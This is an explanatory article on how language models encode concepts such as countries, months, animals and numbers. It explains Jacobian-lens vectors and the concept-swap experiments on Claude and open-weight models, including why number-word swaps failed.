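# How language models encode numbers, months, countries and animals, and why some of these concepts can be swapped inside the model and others cannot

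## What does it mean for a language model to encode a concept?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. All the steps in between operate on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. They have found that many familiar concepts, such as a country, a month or the mood of a film review, correspond to patterns in the vectors. They can sometimes edit such a pattern and make the model answer as if the text had been about something else.

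A language model encodes a concept in the weaker sense if its internal vectors differ in some regular way when the concept is present, so that an outside observer could detect it. It encodes the concept in the stronger sense if its later computation depends on that difference. Researchers can easily gather evidence for the weaker claim and then write as if it supported the stronger one.

### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

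A language model comes with a program called a tokenizer, which first splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, the units the model works on. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

Each token then becomes a vector, which has 5,376 entries in Google's Gemma3-27B, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running vector at one text position is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is called an activation. Every layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the position of "is" can draw on the position of "France". Every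 layer also has a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately.

The AI company Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the two ends of this process in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a long paper from July 2026. At the first layer the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer it has become something from which the prediction follows by one multiplication, with a fixed table of numbers known as the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its row with the final vector (multiply the entries pairwise and add up), and a standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Write λ(x) for the final vector that the text x produces and γ(y) for the row of token y:

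P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

For the France prompt, the row for "Paris" should score highest. To write a longer answer, the software appends the new token and runs the model again.

At some point in the model's computation, the activations must represent that the country is France rather than, say, China. They could do this in several ways.

### Directions, subspaces and curves

The simplest way for a model to encode a concept is as a single direction, represented by a vector v of length one. The dot product of an activation with v gives the amount of the concept. Sentiment is a natural candidate, since it runs from negative through neutral to positive.

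The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to concepts at large. Its roots lie in an observation about older word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers were using the phrase for three separate claims. One is that pairs like king and queen all differ along a common line. Another is that a linear formula can measure the concept. The last is that adding a fixed vector can change the concept while leaving unrelated concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these go together. Part of the reason is visible in the softmax formula. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and everything else cancels:

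log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

If the vector differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all point the same way, then a single direction determines the odds of one word over the other in every such pair.

This argument applies only to the last layer, where the unembedding matrix acts directly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of citing it for earlier layers. This matters in practice because, in the sentiment studies they review, edits had the most effect in the middle layers, which the proof does not cover.

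The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some are). Known counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is so loose that almost nothing could refute it, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. They recount one case in which the choice of concept made a large difference. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, looked for a linear code for black and white discs, and got 62–75% accuracy. When they looked in the same model for "my disc" and "your disc" instead, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

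A concept may also need several coordinates at once, and so a subspace of several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that an activation is a sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first claim. The features they found still fit inside small flat subspaces, and are non-linear only in the sense that each subspace has more than one dimension.

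Any two directions make a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a many-dimensional feature is genuine. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two options for the vertical one, so the coordinates are far from independent, and most points need both coordinates, so the two do occur together. The researchers found that days of the week form such a circle in several models.

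The circle is an example of another form of encoding, in which a concept's values are ordered points on a curve, or manifold. A subspace determines only how many coordinates there are, while the curve also determines which combinations of them occur and in what order. When values are evenly spaced on a straight line, the step from each value to the next is the same vector. On a circle of weekdays, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday falls inside the circle, where there is no day. An edit that is safe for a concept encoded as a direction could therefore, on a curve, produce an activation that ordinary text never produces.

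Models seem to encode far more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which says that models do this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between concepts.

### Why researchers edit activations as well as reading them

Researchers usually look for a concept with a linear probe, which gives each entry of the activation a weight. The weights are fitted so that the weighted sum predicts whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can even succeed by memorising which words go with which label.

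Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained tiny two-layer models on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Probes could recover the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but erasing the directions that the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance matches by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Further tests suggested that the depth directions do play some part in setting up the attention link. Still, the probe results alone could not have shown which signal the task depended on.

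A large language model can encode a concept but use it for only some tasks. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found that they could read the concept "Spanish" from its activations whatever the task. They then replaced the Spanish component with the French one. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

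The standard way to test whether a model uses an encoded concept is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model now ranks "Paris" above "Rome", that activation was sufficient to transfer the landmark. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, for example, would locate activations that encode the prompt's language instead.

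A failed patch is harder to interpret, because a component can matter even when the experiment shows no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that must both be right for the answer to change, so patching only one does nothing. Corrupting one component also does nothing if the other is enough by itself.

Overwriting a whole activation can also change more than the country. Suppose, in an invented example with three dimensions, that the Colosseum activation is (1, 7, 6) and the Louvre activation is (4, 2, 2). Patching replaces all three entries, including the 7, which may have nothing to do with landmarks. To change only the country, we need a vector for the country.

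The most common way to get such a vector is to take a difference of means. Suppose two prompts about France give the activations (5, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3), which average (4, 2, 2). Two prompts about Italy give (0, 1, 5) and (2, 3, 7), which average (1, 2, 6). Subtracting the Italian average from the French one gives (3, 0, −4). The middle entry varies between prompts, but its average is the same for both countries, so it cancels. Adding the vector to the Colosseum activation gives (4, 7, 2), which matches the Louvre activation in the first and third entries, where the countries differ, and keeps the Colosseum's 7 in the second. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related edit, which patches only the coordinate along a chosen direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. With these numbers, the two edits give the same result.

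The choice of comparison set changes what a concept's vector represents. Subtracting Italy's activation from France's removes whatever the two have in common, including being a country, while subtracting an average over assorted nouns would leave "country" in. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats a contrast with an opposite and a contrast with a neutral reference set as different vectors. Anthropic's version of the recipe takes the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracts the mean over 100 other concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a similar recipe produced vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.032, about what one would expect from superposition, though the values varied widely.

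### The numeral, the word and the quantity

It is fairly clear what a vector for France should represent, but a vector for five could represent the numeral "5", the word "five" or the quantity. The numeral and the word are separate tokens with separate rows in the unembedding matrix. The quantity can be relevant even when neither token has appeared, as in a question about how many fingers are on one hand.

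The evidence is mixed on whether models represent a number the same way when it is written as a digit and as a word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers one to nine into sentences in both formats. In two-dimensional plots, the formats fell in distinct regions, but the numbers were arranged similarly within each. Such plots distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. In one model specialised for mathematics, odd and even numbers separated along the same direction in both formats. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that "5+3" and "five plus three" produce similar activations in Llama-3. Overall, the two formats seem to share some structure, though their locations in the model don't fully coincide.

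Even a numeral is ambiguous, since 911 may be a quantity or a telephone number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports how six models rated the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. Distance in value, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings. The number of digit edits needed to turn one string into the other accounted for about 21%, and the two measures together for about 73%. For example, 200 is next to 199 in value but much closer to 100 as a string, because only the first digit differs. Stating in the prompt that the items were integers weakened the string effect but didn't remove it.

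The tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces before the model receives them. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that Qwen models and early Llama models get one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Those pieces don't line up with the millions, thousands and units of 1,234,567, and the model can't determine the place value of the opening 123 until it has seen how many digits follow. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gives token counts for two Claude models that fit the same grouping.

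When Anthropic's researchers replaced one concept's vector with another's inside Claude, the edit worked on countries but failed on number words. A short number word like "five" is usually a single token, so it should avoid the problem described above and be about as easy to edit as "France".

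## Which concepts could be swapped in Anthropic's experiment?

Anthropic's researchers swapped vectors computed with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, rather than differences of means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced this method. The J-lens vector for "France" captures how an activation would have to change to make the model more likely to output the word "France", either immediately or later in the text. A difference-of-means vector for France, by contrast, captures how activations differ when the text is about France. The two vectors can point in different directions, which matters for interpreting the failure on number words.

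### How the Jacobian lens gives each token a vector

Pick one prompt, one layer and one token position, and add a tiny amount to a single entry of the activation there. The later layers carry the change forward, so the entries of the final vector shift slightly, both at that position and at the positions after it. Dividing each shift by the size of the nudge gives a rate. Repeating this for every entry of the activation fills a square table of rates, which is the Jacobian matrix of calculus. (In practice, software gets the same rates by working backwards through the model's calculations, without nudging anything.)

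One prompt's Jacobian mixes the general with the particular. Suppose, as an invented example, that strengthening the idea of France makes the word "France" more likely in a travel diary, but less likely in a quiz where "France" was the previous answer. Neither effect alone is a good guide to what the direction does in general. To isolate the general part, the researchers averaged over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. Within each stretch they averaged over every position t and every position t′ at or after it. Write h_ℓ,t for the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and E for the average:

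J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

This gives one matrix for each layer, which converts a small change at that layer into the average change it causes at the end of the model.

The next step brings in the vocabulary. Combining γ(y), the row of token y in the unembedding matrix, with the averaged Jacobian gives the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ:

v_y = J_ℓᵀ γ(y)

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. If we ignore the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding, a small step along v_y raises the score of y more, on average, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Every token has its own vector at each layer, so "five" and "5" have different vectors.

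The researchers read an activation by taking its dot product with each J-lens vector to score every token, then sorting the tokens by score. The top of the list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The logit lens, an older method, skips the averaged Jacobian and applies the unembedding rows directly to earlier layers. It gives similar lists late in the model and mostly unreadable fragments earlier on. The J-lens lists are noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the last few layers they only show the next token. The useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

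It isn't obvious that an average over so many contexts should mean anything. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a Jacobian describes small changes around one particular activation, and that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, the strength of the averaged response is a product:

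‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a step along v has at the final layer. The other two factors measure how consistent that effect is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, as it might for a document's topic but not for a word's part of speech. The context coherence ρ_c is high if the effect is the same in different texts.

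Suppose, as a made-up example, that one direction has a large effect of 10 but a context coherence of only 0.05. It scores 0.5 at best, while a direction with a modest effect of 2 and both coherences at 0.9 scores 1.62. So a direction can have a large effect in every prompt and still almost vanish from the average, because its effect differs from one prompt to the next. A number's effect on the output seems likely to depend heavily on how the text uses it, though nothing in the algebra is specific to numbers.

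### The J-space

The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding together a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, in nonnegative amounts. The researchers limit the number of vectors because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so without a limit one could build any activation, in many different ways. In three dimensions, with two vectors allowed at a time, the J-space would consist of flat wedges, one between each pair of vectors.

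Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. The best-fitting combination of J-lens vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. The researchers nevertheless argue that the J-space plays a role in Claude similar to that of the "global workspace" in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers designed the swap experiment to test whether the J-space works similarly. If many parts of the model draw on the same France vector, one edit to that vector should change the capital, the language and the continent together.

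### What a swap does to an activation

Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the source concept, the one in the prompt, and v_t that of the target concept, the one to put in its place. Any activation h splits into a part that lies in the plane of these two vectors and a remainder at right angles to that plane. The part in the plane equals c_s v_s + c_t v_t for exactly one pair of numbers c_s and c_t, and these are the coordinates that the swap exchanges. Let V be the matrix with v_s and v_t as its columns. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ recovers the coordinates from h, and σ exchanges them:

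c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, if v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = 3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8), the coordinates are 3 and 1. Swapping them gives h′ = v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4).

The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two vectors. The plain dot products of h with v_s and v_t are 3.6 and 2.8, which makes the two concepts look almost equally present because each dot product includes part of the other concept's contribution.

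A few more facts about the swap follow from the formula. These are derivations from it, not claims that Anthropic's researchers make. The two entries of σ(c) − c are c_t − c_s and c_s − c_t, so the edit simplifies to

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap therefore always moves the activation along v_t − v_s, the line from the source vector to the target vector. In the example, the step is 2 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (−0.8, 1.6). The size of the step depends on how much more of the source than of the target the activation contained. If it contained neither, the swap barely changes it. If it contained more of the target, the swap moves it the wrong way, toward the source.

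When v_s and v_t have the same length L, the swap is also a reflection. Write d = v_t − v_s. The remainder of h is perpendicular to both vectors and contributes nothing to h · d, which comes to (c_t − c_s)(L² − v_s · v_t). The product d · d comes to 2(L² − v_s · v_t). Dividing the one by the other gives (c_t − c_s)/2, and substituting this into the simplified formula gives

h′ = h − 2 (h · d / d · d) d

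That is the standard formula for the mirror image of h in the plane through the origin perpendicular to d (a hyperplane, in more than three dimensions). Reflections preserve length, so 3.6² + 0.8² and 2.8² + 2.4² both equal 13.6. A swap between vectors of equal length therefore doesn't make the activation unusually large or small, but the mirror image could still be a point that ordinary text never produces. If the vectors have different lengths, the step still runs along v_t − v_s, but the activation's length can change.

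The researchers also tried a double-strength swap, which subtracts twice as much of the source vector and adds twice as much of the target vector. In the example, this changes the coordinates from (3, 1) to (−1, 5) and the activation to (2, 4). The result overshoots the mirror image and makes the source concept's coordinate negative.

### The 192 trials

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four categories of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members, which make twelve ordered pairs of a source and a different target. Each category also had four functions, which are prompt templates for different facts about the same concept. The country templates included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". Testing every pair with every function in each category gave 192 trials.

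In each trial, the researchers gave the model a prompt about the source and applied the swap at every token position across a band of intermediate layers. They counted the trial as a success if the model's top-ranked next token was the right answer for the target. When they swapped China in for France, for instance, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The edit was the same each time, so the answers must have differed because the model used the edited activations differently in each prompt.

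| Category | Successes at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the swaps as working partially for months and rarely for animals. If swaps succeeded more often for months than for animals, months account for at least 18 of the 34 successes and animals for at most 16.

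When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept. The target's answer often appeared further down the ranking, which the researchers took as a sign that the swap had moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, which partly supports this interpretation. Countries can account for at most 48 of those successes, so the other three categories must have had at least 53 out of 144, up from 34. But a success at double strength is weaker evidence about how the model represents a concept, because a large enough push along a vector connected with a word may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that vector much.

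Chance is an unlikely explanation for the zero. If 48 independent trials each had a 6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. But these trials are not independent. They reuse four number words and four functions, so a quirk of one function could make twelve trials fail together. The overall success rate was similar on another model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports 42% on Qwen3.6-27B with the same kind of experiment, compared with Anthropic's 40% on Claude.

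### Loading, and two readings of the number failure

Most of the failed swaps involved a source concept that was weak in the J-lens before the edit. The researchers measured this strength as the concept's loading, the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector. They averaged it over the position of the concept in the prompt and the position where the model gives its answer. Loading was a good predictor of whether a swap would succeed. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

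Some of this relation probably comes from the arithmetic of the swap. The size of the edit is proportional to c_s − c_t, so the edit is small when the source concept has a low loading on its own vector. A low-loading swap may then fail because it hardly changes the activation, which makes it hard to treat loading as an independent explanation of why some categories were hard to swap. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why "five" has such a low loading on the vector for "five" when the word appears in the prompt.

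The researchers offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Claude may compute with small integers outside the workspace, in circuits that don't use the J-space. Or the number may be in the workspace, but in a form that doesn't align with the J-lens vectors for number tokens. The J-lens can only find concepts with single-token names, and its vector for "five" relates specifically to producing that token. If Claude works with something closer to a quantity, it may not match any single token's vector well. The researchers expect this mismatch to explain some failures in their other swap experiments too. They also built a variant, the template lens, which provides vectors for multi-token words.

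Under both readings, the J-lens swap fails but a different edit could succeed. If the J-lens vector for "five" is merely the wrong one, a single better vector should work across all four number functions, as the France vector worked across facts about France. If the model instead handles small integers outside any shared workspace, each function might need its own edit.

### Number swaps that worked

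Two other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that some numbers can be swapped with the J-lens, despite the 0 of 48 result.

In one test of counting, the researchers showed the model short passages broken into lines of roughly equal width. The model then had to continue the passage, state how many characters were in a line, or give the first letter of that number's name. For each task, the researchers applied a larger swap that mapped every count from 40 to 49 to the count twenty higher.

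The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when the model had to state the count, and from F (as in "forty") to S (as in "sixty") when it had to give the first letter. The model never outputs a number in the first-letter task, so the swap must have altered a number that the model was using as the input to a further step. The swap failed to do this for the number words in the main experiment. The result was similar across eleven passages.

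The new answer, 65, is one less than the 66 an exact mapping would give, possibly because the activations contain several neighbouring counts at once. In a related experiment, the model was silently counting a line of 40 characters, and the J-lens list contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Swapping coordinates for such a mixture would move the whole cluster, and the model might then output a neighbouring number.

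When the model only had to continue the passage, however, no number tokens appeared in the J-lens, and the swap did not move the line break. The model still broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length somehow. Similarly, in the experiment with the Spanish passages, swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answers about the language but not the language it wrote in. But the word "Spanish" was visible in the J-lens during every task, whereas the line length appeared only when the question called for it. The model can evidently hold the same number in a form that the J-lens detects or in one that it misses, depending on the task.

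The other experiment used the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The correct steps are 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, the token "21" reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the model, "42" at about 79%, and "49" only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order with difference-of-means vectors instead of J-lens vectors. For the first step, they compared sums where the intermediate result was some other number with sums where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the final answer when they did it at around 71%, but had little effect at earlier or later layers. The same kind of edit worked for 42 at around 79%, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

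They then applied J-lens swaps to the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at every position and across the upper half of the layers:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | Implied answer more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
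| 4 or 17 for another number | The corresponding total | Almost no effect |

Swapping in 63 led to 133 or 70 depending on which number it replaced, so the later steps of the calculation must have used the new value. These results are hard to explain as just a push towards some larger number or towards saying "63". The swap from "doubled" to "tripled" is more surprising, since neither word is in the prompt. It suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into one operation before carrying it out.

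The failed swaps may be more informative about the main experiment. In this sum, the numbers the model had worked out were easy to swap, but swaps of numbers written in the prompt partly or completely failed. The number words in the 192 trials were also written in the prompt. The researchers conclude that the model performs the first addition outside the J-space, which fits their reading that Claude can compute with small integers outside it. Alternatively, the model may have combined 4 and 17 before the upper half of the layers, in which case the swap came too late to have an effect.

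A concept's appearance in the prompt can't fully explain why some swaps fail, because the countries in the main experiment also appeared in the prompt, and 42 of their 48 swaps succeeded. The main experiment used small integers written as words, while the arithmetic experiment used numerals and most of its successful swaps involved two-digit numbers. The researchers also edited different layers in the two experiments. The comparison between 17 and 21 is better controlled, because both are two-digit numerals in the same calculation and the researchers edited the same range of layers for both.

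### Concepts that the prompt only implies

The results for animals also depended on the task. In the main experiment, swaps between animals seldom changed the model's answer. A swap did change the answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt never names the animal, but "spider" appears in the J-lens in the middle of the model. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, even though they had edited the animal and not the number.

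These are called two-hop prompts because the model has to get from the clue to an unstated concept, and from that concept to the answer. The researchers tested 50 of them, replacing the unstated concept with one chosen at random from the same category. The swap made the replacement's answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether the spider swap works only because the concept vectors partly contain the answers. If the J-lens vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with that for "6", the edit could change the output without the model ever looking up how many legs an ant has. They compared swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's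 depth. This is evidence against the overlap explanation, because an answer contained in the spider vector should have acted at the same depth as the answer itself.

The researchers also tested whether the J-lens had found the part of the concept that the model uses. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a difference-of-means vector for each unstated concept from varied prompts that hint at it. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it gave the intended answer on 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for plain J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked on 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back in. For these concepts, the J-lens therefore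 seems to have found a small component that is responsible for most of the vector's effect on the model's answer.

The 70% success rate on two-hop prompts isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the main experiment. For the two-hop prompts, the researchers say they confirmed that the unstated concept appeared in the J-lens before swapping it. The main experiment included number words whether or not they appeared there, and these had the lowest loading of the four categories. Prompts where the concept is known to appear in the J-lens should produce more successful swaps, even if the model handles all the concepts alike.

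Swaps also worked on rhyme words and adjectives, not just on entities and quantities. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme it with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". In another test, they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the English word "big" appeared in the J-lens. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

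The success rate was also high on a simpler task, in which the researchers told the model to think of a member of a category and then name it. The fourteen categories included countries and animals. The researchers swapped the model's choice for a random alternative that had not been among its ten most likely answers. In one trial, they swapped soccer for rugby, and the model then reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The alternative reached the model's top five answers on 88% of trials, a looser standard than in the main experiment, where it had to come first. This task also suits the J-lens best, because the vector for "rugby" is constructed to make the model more likely to say "rugby". In the main experiment, the model had to look up a fact about the new concept rather than just name it.

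## Do the swaps work the same way in other models?

Swaps between number words also failed in every trial on two other models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Wang and Reid repeated Anthropic's 192 trials on these two and on Qwen3.6-27B, all of which have public weights. They published counts by category for Ouro and Huginn, so the evidence for the ranking of the four categories no longer comes from Claude alone. For Qwen, a conventional transformer with about the same success rate as Claude, they stored only the total of 80 successful swaps.

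### The same four categories in Ouro and Huginn

Ouro and Huginn are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers. Lens vectors calculated for the final output didn't work well in earlier loops, so Wang and Reid calculated a separate set for the end of each Ouro loop and for several points in Huginn's repetitions. The table shows how many of the 48 swaps in each category succeeded.

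| Model and layers edited | Countries | Months | Animals | Number words | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Huginn, last three stages | 12 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Huginn, last three stages, double strength | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

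Country swaps came first or tied for first in every row, and number-word swaps never succeeded. Months did better than animals on Huginn, as they seem to have done on Claude, but on Ouro their order depended on which loops the researchers edited.

The ranks of the competing answers suggest why. When the researchers edited only loop 2 and the swap failed, the new answer typically rose to rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Ouro had apparently recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Editing only loop 4 was too late, because the original answer was already in first place and the new one rose only to about rank 11. Animal swaps succeeded much more often when the edit covered all three loops, whereas most country swaps succeeded either way.

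A swap also fails if the model doesn't know the right answer for the target. Without any edit, Ouro answered 42 of 64 prompts correctly and Huginn only 28. Those totals cover all four categories, so a model could score zero on number swaps because it was bad at the number prompts. This is unlikely for Ouro, where the original answer had a median rank of 1 in every category by the end of loop 2, but it is harder to rule out for Huginn, so Huginn's zero is weaker evidence.

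Wang and Reid also measured how much the lens vectors within each category overlap on Ouro. The average cosine similarity was 0.36 for countries, 0.39 for animals, 0.64 for number words and 0.67 for months. A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, so more overlap makes the edit smaller. For unit vectors, that difference has length √(2 − 2 cos θ), which is about 1.13 for countries, 0.85 for number words and 0.81 for months. Overlap alone can't explain why no number-word swaps worked, because 16 month swaps worked even though the month vectors overlap slightly more.

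The zero results on the number prompts for Claude, Ouro and Huginn are not independent. Wang and Reid reimplemented Anthropic's experiment, so a quirk of those prompts could affect all three.

The lens vectors themselves may also be similar across models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families by checking whether words with similar lens vectors in one model also had similar lens vectors in another. On a scale from about 0 (unrelated arrangements) to 1 (matching ones), models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding rows alone. A rotation fitted on some words also mapped the vectors of other words from one model to another, where they still steered the output. So if lens vectors work poorly for number words in one model, they might work poorly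 in many. However, Murphy and Brostow used only lower-case words of at least four letters, which excludes the names of countries and months.

### Two formulas for a swap

Wang and Reid's edit on Qwen, Ouro and Huginn differed slightly from Anthropic's. Anthropic's researchers exchanged the activation's coordinates on the two concept vectors. Wang and Reid took the activation's dot product with the source vector and moved that amount from the source to the target, an edit they call projection transfer. With vectors of length one, the two formulas are:

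exchange: h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

projection transfer: h′ = h + (h · v_s)(v_t − v_s)

The exchange and projection transfer both move the activation along the same line, but by different amounts. In the earlier example, with v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3.6, 0.8), the exchange adds 2 times the difference vector v_t − v_s to h, Anthropic's double-strength swap adds 4 times that vector, and projection transfer adds 3.6 times it. Projection transfer can therefore already be nearly as strong as a double-strength swap. That may be why doubling the strength raised Claude's successes from 76 to 101 but cut Ouro's from 73 to 14.

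The formulas also behave differently when researchers apply them at successive layers. Exchanging two coordinates twice restores the original values, so the second edit can undo the first if the lens vectors barely change between neighbouring layers. Repeating a projection transfer between overlapping vectors usually moves the activation further towards the target.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, later ran the 192 trials on five more models, this time with the exchange formula:

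| Model | Type | Successes out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Conventional transformer | 13 |
| Mamba-1 | Recurrent | 30 |
| Mamba-2 | Recurrent | 12 |
| Mamba-3 | Recurrent | 23 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Mixture of the two | 29 |

The recurrent models keep a running memory that they update at each token, and the researchers edited this memory along with the residual stream. In a related test on two of the Mamba models, edits along random directions gave the target's answer in 2 to 4 of 192 trials, so even the low counts are probably above chance. The low counts may be due to the models' limited ability as well as the choice of formula. Most of these models are small, and without any edit they answered only 19 to 49 of 90 two-hop prompts correctly.

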